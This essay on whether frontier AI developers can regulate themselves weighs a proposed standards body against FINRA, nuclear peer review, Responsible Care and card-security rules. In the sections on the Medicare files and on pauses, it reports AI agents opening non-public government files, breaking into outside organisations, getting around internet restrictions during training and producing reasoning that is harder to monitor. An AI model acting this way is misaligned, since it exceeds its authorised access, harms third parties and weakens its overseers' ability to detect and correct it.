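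Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but came to support it cautiously. They worry that Anthropic now has less to lose by releasing a dangerous model, because a report that admits high risk won't cause the outcry that a broken pledge would have. They also worry that companies which copied the original policy will weaken theirs too. But they think Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that keeping the pledge would have given it a reason to understate the risks.

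In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that explains its decisions to proceed. It still grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and it needs outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April it added a clarification to the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic 2026, version history). This doesn't replace the pledge, because it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

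A body like SAFA could solve only part of Anthropic's problem. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to stop at the same threshold, none would lose ground to the other two, but all three could still lose ground to Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. SAFA would also face the same inconclusive biology tests. And it couldn't supply the help from security agencies that RAND thought necessary, so Anthropic's reasoning implies that industry needs a government for this.

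### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The case shows how one company handled bad news that nobody else knew.

For at least a month, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect what its agent had done. After OpenAI found out, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it learned. A company needs some time to establish what happened before it contacts a foreign government, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

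It is hard to say which voluntary commitment OpenAI broke. The White House commitments of 2023 included sharing information about risks with governments, but they set no deadline. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for this commitment because the company had a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute that gave the institute access to its models for testing. That arrangement did not help the Australian government, which didn't know someone had opened its files. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grade for OpenAI doesn't reflect the case either.

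A company acting alone has a reason to delay disclosing an incident, since early disclosure brings bad publicity that competitors with similar incidents may avoid. SAFA's planned rules on incident reporting could weaken that incentive by setting a common deadline, such as three days from discovery. The rules would also have to require companies to notify the victim, because a report that went only to SAFA would still have left the Australian government uninformed. A reporting deadline would not have helped before August, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the incident.

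### Pauses without a legal order

The strongest evidence in the companies' favour comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the option of a pause earlier that year, but in July the Future of Life Institute observed that their conditions for pausing were very demanding. Several well-resourced companies in different countries would have to stop at the same time on terms each could verify, and no company had committed to go first.

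Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work anyway. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

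OpenAI went further in September. On 20 September, an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and the company stopped the run. It then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

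These decisions suggest that companies will sometimes give up revenue or time for safety even when no law forces them to. The shelved release is the best example, because OpenAI acted on its own test results and gave up a planned product. The training pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or harmed others. They were also partial, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to resume.

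The companies also faced government pressure. In June, the Trump administration had effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back another, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI. The government did not order the later pauses, but both companies knew it could intervene if they handled an incident badly.

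A developer that has lost control of its own agents has good reasons to pause, whatever its competitors do. A developer has much less reason to pause when a test suggests that a model might be dangerous, but nothing has gone wrong yet and a competitor is about to release something similar. The abandoned pause pledges were meant for that situation, but most of the pauses in 2026 happened because developers had lost control of their agents.

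AI companies' safety commitments depend partly on what their competitors do. Within months of Anthropic adopting its safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, which Anthropic counts among its policy's successes. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that developers now tend to excuse themselves from applying their frameworks strictly when competitors don't follow similar practices. These exemption clauses mean that one company weakening its practices can release others from their commitments. A shared standard would have to remove the clauses and set a common rule for when work stops and who decides that it can resume. In the pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept the decision to resume for themselves.

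## What could a private standards body do to a company that refuses?

A private standards body could publicise a company's refusal to follow its rules, expel the company, or charge a penalty the company had agreed to by contract. A company that never joined would face only the publicity. To put more pressure on outsiders, the body would need help from the cloud providers, insurers, customers and investors those companies depend on, and most of these have commercial reasons not to help.

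### When it pays to comply

A company that cares only about money will follow a standard when

p × S + B > G

- p is the probability that someone detects a breach and can prove it.
- S is the sanction, meaning everything the company loses if someone catches it, including fines, customers and any safety certificate.
- B is the private benefit of membership, which the company gets by following the rules even if nobody is checking. Other members might help it fix a dangerous flaw, for example.
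- G is the gain from breaking the standard, such as the profit from releasing a model early.

For a frontier developer, G can be large. Anthropic earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Yeni Şafak's report on the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. If a model sells best for six months before something better replaces it, its developer could lose up to a third of that period to a two-month delay.

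Suppose a SAFA member's model fails a test for hacking ability, and the standard requires the company to delay release for two months while it adds safeguards. (These numbers are invented.) Releasing the model at once would earn the company an extra $1 billion, plus $0.5 billion for each outside rival that could win its customers during a delay. With one such rival, G is $1.5 billion. If the company hides the test result, SAFA has a 60% chance of finding out, which would cost the company $2 billion. B is $0.4 billion. The left side of the inequality is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4, or $1.6 billion, which is slightly more than G, so the company waits.

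| Case | Detection (p) | Sanction (S) | Outside rivals | p × S + B | Gain (G) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | $2.0bn | 1 | $1.6bn | $1.5bn | Waits |
| Weaker detection | 30% | $2.0bn | 1 | $1.0bn | $1.5bn | Releases early |
| Weaker sanction | 60% | $0.5bn | 1 | $0.7bn | $1.5bn | Releases early |
| Weaker sanction, certain detection | 100% | $0.5bn | 1 | $0.9bn | $1.5bn | Releases early |
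| More rivals | 60% | $2.0bn | 3 | $1.6bn | $2.5bn | Releases early |
| More rivals, certain detection | 100% | $2.0bn | 3 | $2.4bn | $2.5bn | Releases early |

If being caught costs only $0.5 billion, the company releases early even when it is certain SAFA will find out. This is a problem for SAFA's plan, which so far includes tests and auditors but no sanctions. Outside rivals can also make a working regime fail. With three of them, a $2 billion sanction is too small to prevent early release even with perfect detection, and at the original 60% detection rate SAFA would need a sanction of $3.5 billion.

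Real companies have to guess at p and S. They also have motives other than money, and sometimes hold back even when no standards body can penalise them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

The calculation is different for a company deciding whether to join. An outsider has made no promise to SAFA, so SAFA has no breach to detect and p × S is close to zero. The company will join only if B is worth more than the freedom it gives up. B here includes the reputation that comes with membership, because an outsider has none of it.

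### What membership is worth

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members benefit from a shared reputation. Customers usually can't see how carefully a company behaves, but they can see whether it belongs to a programme with a good name. In return for this reputation, which the programme can deny to everyone else, members accept costs that the law doesn't impose on them.

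Joining has to cost enough to keep careless developers out, but not so much that careful ones stay out too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good reputation is worth $300 million a year to each member. Meeting the standard costs a careful developer $100 million, because it already runs most of the tests, and costs a careless one $500 million. Only the careful developer joins, so customers can tell the two apart. If a looser standard cost the careless developer only $200 million, it would join too, and customers could no longer tell them apart by membership. If a stricter standard cost the careful developer $400 million, neither would join.

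A club can also fail after companies join, if members benefit from its reputation while neglecting its rules. Potoski and Prakash recommend audits, public disclosure and sanctions to prevent this.

SAFA's founders already do much of what a shared standard would probably require, so they could join cheaply while other developers spent money to catch up. Customers might see that spending as proof of quality, while competitors might see it as a barrier to entry. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but points out that the large developers are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. SAFA could answer the suspicion that its standard protects its founders from competition by showing how each expensive requirement reduces a particular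 risk.

A club can reserve its reputation for its members, but companies outside SAFA could still free ride on its safety work. They would be safer if SAFA made a disaster less likely, and they would benefit if its members' good behaviour persuaded governments not to regulate. Meanwhile, they could sell to customers who didn't want to wait for a member's delayed model.

Companies that stay out are also likely to be riskier than those that join, because a standard burdens developers with weak safeguards the most. For some dangers, the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is. If five companies' models refuse to help make a nerve agent and a sixth company's model agrees, a would-be poisoner will use the sixth. Anthropic warned investors that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures and that its own precautions might not fully mitigate the resulting risks, according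 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A standard that covers only some companies can still be useful if those companies build the most capable models. It could keep a dangerous ability from the public until other developers matched it, giving people time to fix software flaws or prepare other defences.

### Who would stay out

Meta is the American company most likely to refuse, since Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination and argues that each company can slow down by itself (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). But he doesn't object to outside checks, and has called for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators" (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). Meta has also agreed, under the White House accord, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Reuters,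 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Meta might use SAFA's tests or a SAFA-certified auditor while rejecting any rule about when to delay a release. SAFA could allow this by offering its testing methods separately from membership. It would learn more about Meta's models, but Meta might get much of the reputation of a member without accepting the hardest rule.

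Meta also has less to gain from membership than Anthropic does. Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI and would suffer badly if customers stopped trusting its models, whereas Meta could still rely on its advertising business.

Developers of open models could not meet some standards. Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. Developers could still test a model before release, but they would have to withhold any model that failed, because users can remove the safeguards from their copies.

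The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed models by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate from Mozilla of just over four months. If SAFA's members held back a model for two months and open developers kept their pace, the gap would shrink by about half. Both estimates are of general capability, so the gap could be larger or smaller in an area such as hacking.

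Customers are willing to switch. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform. Its higher prices explain part of that share, but the spending also suggests that many customers will pay more for a closed model. SAFA would have the best chance of influencing those customers.

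Many of the leading open models come from China. The Chinese company Moonshot sells access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese developer would have little reason to join a body founded by three American competitors, especially if it had to show them its incident reports. SAFA could still download an open model and test it without the developer's permission. If it found a dangerous ability, which it would have a good chance of doing, it would have almost no way to penalise the developer.

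### What the body could do itself

Apart from bad publicity, there are no well-known cases of a frontier developer suffering any of these private sanctions for breaching a shared safety standard. This is partly because no shared standard has been detailed enough for anyone to prove a breach.

SAFA could publicise a breach without anyone else's help. The Future of Life Institute already does something similar with its grades, and three companies that failed in July 2026 are still releasing models. A finding from SAFA might be more damaging, since its auditors would have seen inside the company. But a non-member could dismiss a finding as an attack by its competitors, and SAFA's members might not want to embarrass one another. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei urged companies to respond to a competitor's accident by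 examining their own record. This is good advice for preventing accidents, but if all SAFA's members followed it, SAFA might be slow to name a company that committed a breach.

The threat of expulsion works only on members who value their membership. Expelling a company would also end SAFA's access to it just when it had become more worrying. SAFA has three founders, so it could hardly expel one without damaging itself, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can act together to exclude another. A better threat might be to suspend the certificate for a single model, which would cost the company some sales without ending its membership.

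Contract penalties could be larger. Each member could agree in advance to pay a fixed sum for a breach, much as payment-card networks charge banks when merchants break security rules. Members could deposit the money with a third party so that SAFA wouldn't have to sue to collect it. Companies might accept this more readily at the start, before any of them knows who will want to break the rules first. But the sums would have to be large enough to matter next to the profit from an early release, and American courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the loss. A member that expected to pay might also leave first, unless the contract required notice.

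### What others would have to do

Cloud providers have the most direct power, because a developer without enough chips can't train a model or serve it to customers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic would struggle to replace that capacity quickly if either company cut it off.

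A computing provider that suspended a developer would lose a lot of money. SpaceXAI expects about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once all the capacity is available. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, so they would also lose on their investments and resales. Many providers also compete with the developers they supply. Anthropic's prospectus warns that providers could favour their own models when they allocate computing capacity. It would be hard to tell a genuine safety suspension from an attempt to hurt a rival.

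This sanction would also miss some of the companies that SAFA most needs to reach. Meta has its own data centres, and Chinese developers can use Chinese providers. Musk's company could withhold computing power from Anthropic, a SAFA founder, even though it is not a founder itself. Providers could instead refuse to host only the particular models that lack a certificate, but they would need to put this condition in their contracts before a dispute arose.

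Insurers could charge more, or refuse cover, when a developer doesn't meet a standard. Nuclear insurers already inspect the plants they cover. Anthropic has some reason to want insurance, because it acknowledges that people could sue it for harm its models cause (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But insurers have few past losses to estimate the risk of a severe AI accident from, and the largest accidents could cost more than insurers can pay. A rich developer can also go without insurance. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

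Insurers may have more influence over businesses that use frontier models than over the developers. A hospital has much less money than Anthropic and would find it harder to go without insurance. If hospitals' insurers required certified models, a developer that refused certification would lose hospital customers, whether or not it bought insurance itself.

Large customers could make the same demand directly, as many already do when they ask software suppliers for security audits. They wouldn't need to understand frontier safety, since they could ask for SAFA's certificate. The main difficulty is that a company that insists on a certified model may pay more or wait longer than its competitors, while the benefit of preventing a cyberattack on someone else goes to the would-be victim. Customers are therefore more likely to demand standards that protect their own data than standards on biological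 weapons.

Investors could ask for compliance before they provide money, or sell their shares after a breach. Developers need a great deal of capital, so this could be a powerful sanction. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. Ordinary shareholders can affect the share price but can't easily replace the people in charge.

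Investors may not want more caution. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. Its estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in October, which the newspaper attributes to concerns about growth and competition. If investors mostly reward growth, they will tend to oppose a two-month delay, unless they think an accident would cost more. Anthropic also indicated in the prospectus that it wouldn't slow development on its own, according to Mowshowitz, although it would admit outside evaluators without waiting for others.

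### Do customers already reward safety?

Zuckerberg thinks these sanctions are largely unnecessary because the market already penalises unsafe products. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote in September 2026, so developers have a strong incentive to make their models do what users ask. He adds that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg considers these the two best safeguards. His example is Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking competitors to do the same.

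Jensen Huang made a similar argument while he was chief executive of Nvidia, which has since announced his resignation. He called safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves, ETV Bharat reported, and he considered market forces sufficient, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *回应安全担忧 AI巨头推动设立自律监管机构*. He thought a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

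Zuckerberg's argument holds for some kinds of safety. An agent that ignores instructions or deletes its user's files is a bad product, so developers have a strong reason to improve it. Tom's Hardware reports that on one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but the argument predicts this sort of progress.

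When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it also found that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Customers notice whether a model completes a task, but few would notice that its developer had become less able to detect deception. Competition therefore rewards safety work that helps a model complete tasks much more than work that helps its developer detect deception.

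The argument is weakest when the person harmed isn't a customer. A criminal who asks a model to break into a hospital's network wants one that follows instructions, so pleasing that customer makes the model more dangerous. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, no customer had asked them to do anything, and Hugging Face couldn't have prevented the attack by choosing a different AI supplier.

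Legal liability should help here, because victims can sue a company even if they never bought anything from it. But they first have to find out what happened and prove who caused it, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage (invented numbers again). The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. If the release would earn it $3 billion, the company can expect to profit from a gamble that is bad for everyone else. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the damage the company could be made to pay for.

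Disclosure to investors has a similar gap. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the company's prospectus for containing little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for AI. Such a document could help insurers and customers decide what to demand, but people who have never bought anything from Anthropic still couldn't put pressure on it by withholding purchases.

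## What does self-regulation in other industries show?

American brokers, nuclear operators, chemical companies and card networks have all tried to regulate their own industries, with very different results. Self-regulation has worked best where someone with power over a company's business backed the rules. Federal regulators back the rules for brokers and nuclear plants, and the card networks back the rules for shops. Nobody with that power backed the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, whose members cut pollution no faster than companies outside it.

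| Case | Who must join | Who checks | Penalty | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (brokers) | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | FINRA's own examiners | Fines, suspension, a ban from the industry | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | No law requires it, but every US nuclear operator belongs | Institute staff and engineers from other plants | A poor rating, pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
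| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Members of the main trade association | The companies themselves, and outside auditors since 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | None for the programme, though the government regulates pollution |
| Payment card security standard | Any business that handles card data | Approved assessors for large businesses; most small ones assess themselves | Charges, or losing the ability to take cards | None directly |

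### FINRA and the law behind it

FINRA, the model Hassabis named for an AI standards body, is a private non-profit organisation that gets its power from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended in 1938, lets an association of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate its members. Firms that trade securities for the public must also register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, must join FINRA. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore can't resign and carry on trading. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

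FINRA drafts its rules with advice from member firms, and its board includes both industry and public representatives. It then files the rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and has to approve most substantial changes before they take effect. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself and overturn its penalties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA. SAFA would also write rules, but it has no equivalent of the SEC to review them.

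FINRA mostly punishes people rather than firms. In 2025 it barred 187 people, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. Over the previous five years it expelled 19 firms and barred between 178 and 269 people a year, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. A barred person can't work for any member firm, which in practice ends their career as a broker. Barring is useful because it punishes the person responsible without closing a firm that has thousands of customers. SAFA would find it harder to use this penalty, since AI researchers and executives don't need a licence to work.

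Even FINRA's power to expel depends on the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much unsupervised power Congress can give a private body.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, although InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* noted that the number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10. The drop in cases could mean that brokers behave better, that FINRA has become more lenient, or that it settles more problems informally, and the counts don't show which.

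Member firms provide most of FINRA's money, but it still punishes them. Fines and similar income made up $77.6 million of its roughly $1.74 billion in net revenue in 2025. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA's budget assumes no income from fines, so it doesn't need to fine anyone to pay its staff. SAFA could easily budget the same way. It would be harder for SAFA to find an equivalent of the SEC, which can intervene if FINRA becomes too friendly with the firms that fund it.

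Self-regulation with a government backstop can still miss serious wrongdoing. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his enormous fraud, which collapsed in 2008.

### Nuclear plants and their peers

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to an accident that March, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. James Ellis, who later ran the institute, said the accident had exposed weaknesses in training, operating standards and the way plants shared experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

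INPO's main tool is the peer inspection. Around 2011, a plant could expect one about every 24 months, and the process took five to six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The team includes engineers who run similar reactors elsewhere. These engineers know where a plant is likely to cut corners, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

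The public doesn't see these ratings, but the industry's chief executives hear them at a private meeting. An executive with a poor rating has to face colleagues whose own plants might close if his had an accident. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this situation. After well over a hundred interviews, he concluded that INPO had been a powerful force behind the industry's transformation after Three Mile Island.

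Besides embarrassment, the owner of a badly run plant can face higher insurance premiums even if nothing goes wrong, because the utilities jointly own an insurer that considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. World Nuclear News reports that INPO has also persuaded operators to shut plants down.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but it has twice given the NRC an assessment. The NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered the plant to close, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator who ignores INPO has to consider what the NRC would do if it found out.

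It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, which left no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules during the same years. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO changed executives' behaviour, but they can't separate its effect from the regulator's. INPO and the NRC together also didn't catch every danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, after years of inspections had missed the damage.

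The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill raised the question of whether offshore drilling could copy INPO. The national commission that investigated the spill thought drilling was similar to nuclear power in some ways. Both industries need government permission to operate, and in both the worst company can ruin everyone's reputation (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). But William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, said a drilling version of INPO would need strong backing from a regulator, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

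Competition was another obstacle. Most American utilities in INPO's early years had regional monopolies, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. Oil companies compete, and antitrust law made the INPO model a poorer fit for them. Frontier developers are more like the oil companies, since sharing a safety technique can give rivals clues about how a developer trains its models.

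### Responsible Care and its effects

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care because the public blamed the whole industry for one company's accident, a problem AI executives would recognise. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The main trade association launched the programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

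Members agreed to six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes but did not specify how much they had to reduce pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

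King and Lenox published the best-known test of the programme in 2000. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. Their sample had 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 did by 1996. King and Lenox compared them with the other firms in the sample.

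The study first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, and subtracted that from the facility's actual emissions, so that a large plant wouldn't look bad just because it was large. If similar plants normally emitted 100 weighted units and one emitted 120, for example, it was 20 units dirtier than expected. The study then standardised these differences to make them comparable.

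Members were dirtier than expected when the programme began, and the researchers found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. In some of their models, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference disappeared when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the period, so an effect was hard to detect this way. The evidence that the programme didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

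The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it, while members could point to their membership when critics complained.

Later research was less favourable to the programme on pollution but found a benefit elsewhere. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so members might have polluted more anyway. To allow for this, the researchers used factors that affect whether a company joins but shouldn't directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that participation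 raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

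The split probably exists because accidents hurt the company that has them, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and stops production, so a plant manager has good reason to use whatever advice other members offer. In terms of the compliance inequality, preventing accidents has a large private benefit and cutting emissions has a small one. Similarly, a voluntary AI standard would probably do more to prevent harm to customers than harm to strangers.

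### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care saw outside checks as the obvious remedy. The association announced major changes in 2002 and required third-party certification from 2005. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

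Certification doesn't seem to have changed much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, they could have missed a small improvement, but they should have seen a large one.

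The auditors mainly checked whether a company had a management system, a set of procedures for setting goals and reviewing progress. A company with excellent procedures could still set unambitious goals. The external review in the White House accord has the same weakness. SAFA's plan to certify auditors would improve on this only if its standards specified results, such as which tests a model must pass before release.

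### Payment cards and private penalties

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard describes how businesses should protect card numbers, for example by encrypting them and limiting who can see them. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB agreed on the first version in 2004 and formed a council in 2006 to maintain it. No federal agency wrote the standard or approves changes to it.

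The networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. Visa has a contract with the bank that processes a shop's card payments, and the bank has a contract with the shop. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa can charge the bank, which recovers the money from the shop. The largest retailers need a detailed assessment every year, often by an outside assessor the council has approved, while most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire. As a last resort, the networks can refuse to process a company's payments.

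Card networks have been willing to cut off a payment processor after a security breach. In 2005 intruders gained access to about 40 million card accounts through CardSystems Solutions, a company that processed payments for merchants. Visa and American Express announced that they would stop working with it, and another company bought it within months. No American AI standards body has comparable power over a developer.

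Even so, many businesses don't keep to the standard. Verizon, which assesses companies against it, reported that 55.4% of those it examined fully complied between their annual assessments in 2016, but only 27.9% did in 2019. Some of these failures were probably minor, because a company that misses any one of the standard's hundreds of requirements is not fully compliant. The figures still suggest that many companies prepare for the assessment and then let their security slip.

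It is also hard to show how many breaches the standard prevents. An assessor had certified Heartland Payment Systems, another payment processor, before intruders stole about 130 million card numbers from it in 2008. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators look for violations after a break-in has shown them where the weakness is, and with so many requirements they will usually find one. A fair test would have to record each company's compliance before anyone knew which companies would be breached.

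The card networks had clearer results when they made businesses pay for a specific kind of fraud. From October 2015, an American shop without a chip reader generally had to cover the loss if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. By March 2019, according to Visa, counterfeit fraud at shops that had installed readers was down 87%. Chips are harder to copy than magnetic strips, and some criminals moved to online fraud instead. But the rule gave shops a good reason to install the readers, and nobody had to audit their procedures to check that they had.

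### Does self-regulation need a public threat?

King argues that effective programmes rely on both impartial checks and either pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation. Many people go further and conclude that industries regulate themselves properly only when the government will step in if they don't. FINRA and INPO fit this claim well. Payment cards are the hardest to reconcile with it, because Visa can penalise a bank without waiting for a regulator.

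Public law helps the card networks, but shops comply with the networks' security standard mainly because they need to take cards. Federal law caps a cardholder's loss from credit card fraud at $50, so banks and merchants must cover the rest and have a reason to care about security. Courts enforce the networks' contracts, the Federal Trade Commission has sued companies over careless data security, and Nevada requires businesses that accept cards to follow the standard.

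So the strong claim is wrong, because a private gatekeeper can do a regulator's job if it controls something companies need and has its own reasons to punish carelessness. The card networks meet both conditions. They punish carelessness because fraud costs their banks money and makes customers less willing to use cards. Cloud providers control something most frontier developers need, but they have much less reason to punish carelessness.

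Responsible Care shows that a government threat isn't always enough, either. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) gives avoiding regulation as one of the industry's motives for starting the programme. But new regulation would have applied to every company, whatever each had done. One company's extra effort would barely have changed the chance of a new law, so each had a reason to let others do the work. The NRC can close a single plant, which gives that plant's owner a much stronger reason to listen to INPO. Officials who hint that Washington might regulate AI if the companies don't behave are making the weaker, industry-wide kind of threat.

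Public authorities have a more limited role in accounting. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Stavros Gadinis, 2026) describes how professional bodies founded an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards. It remained a club for 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it became more independent. In 2001 a board replaced the committee, and its full-time members had to give up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use them.

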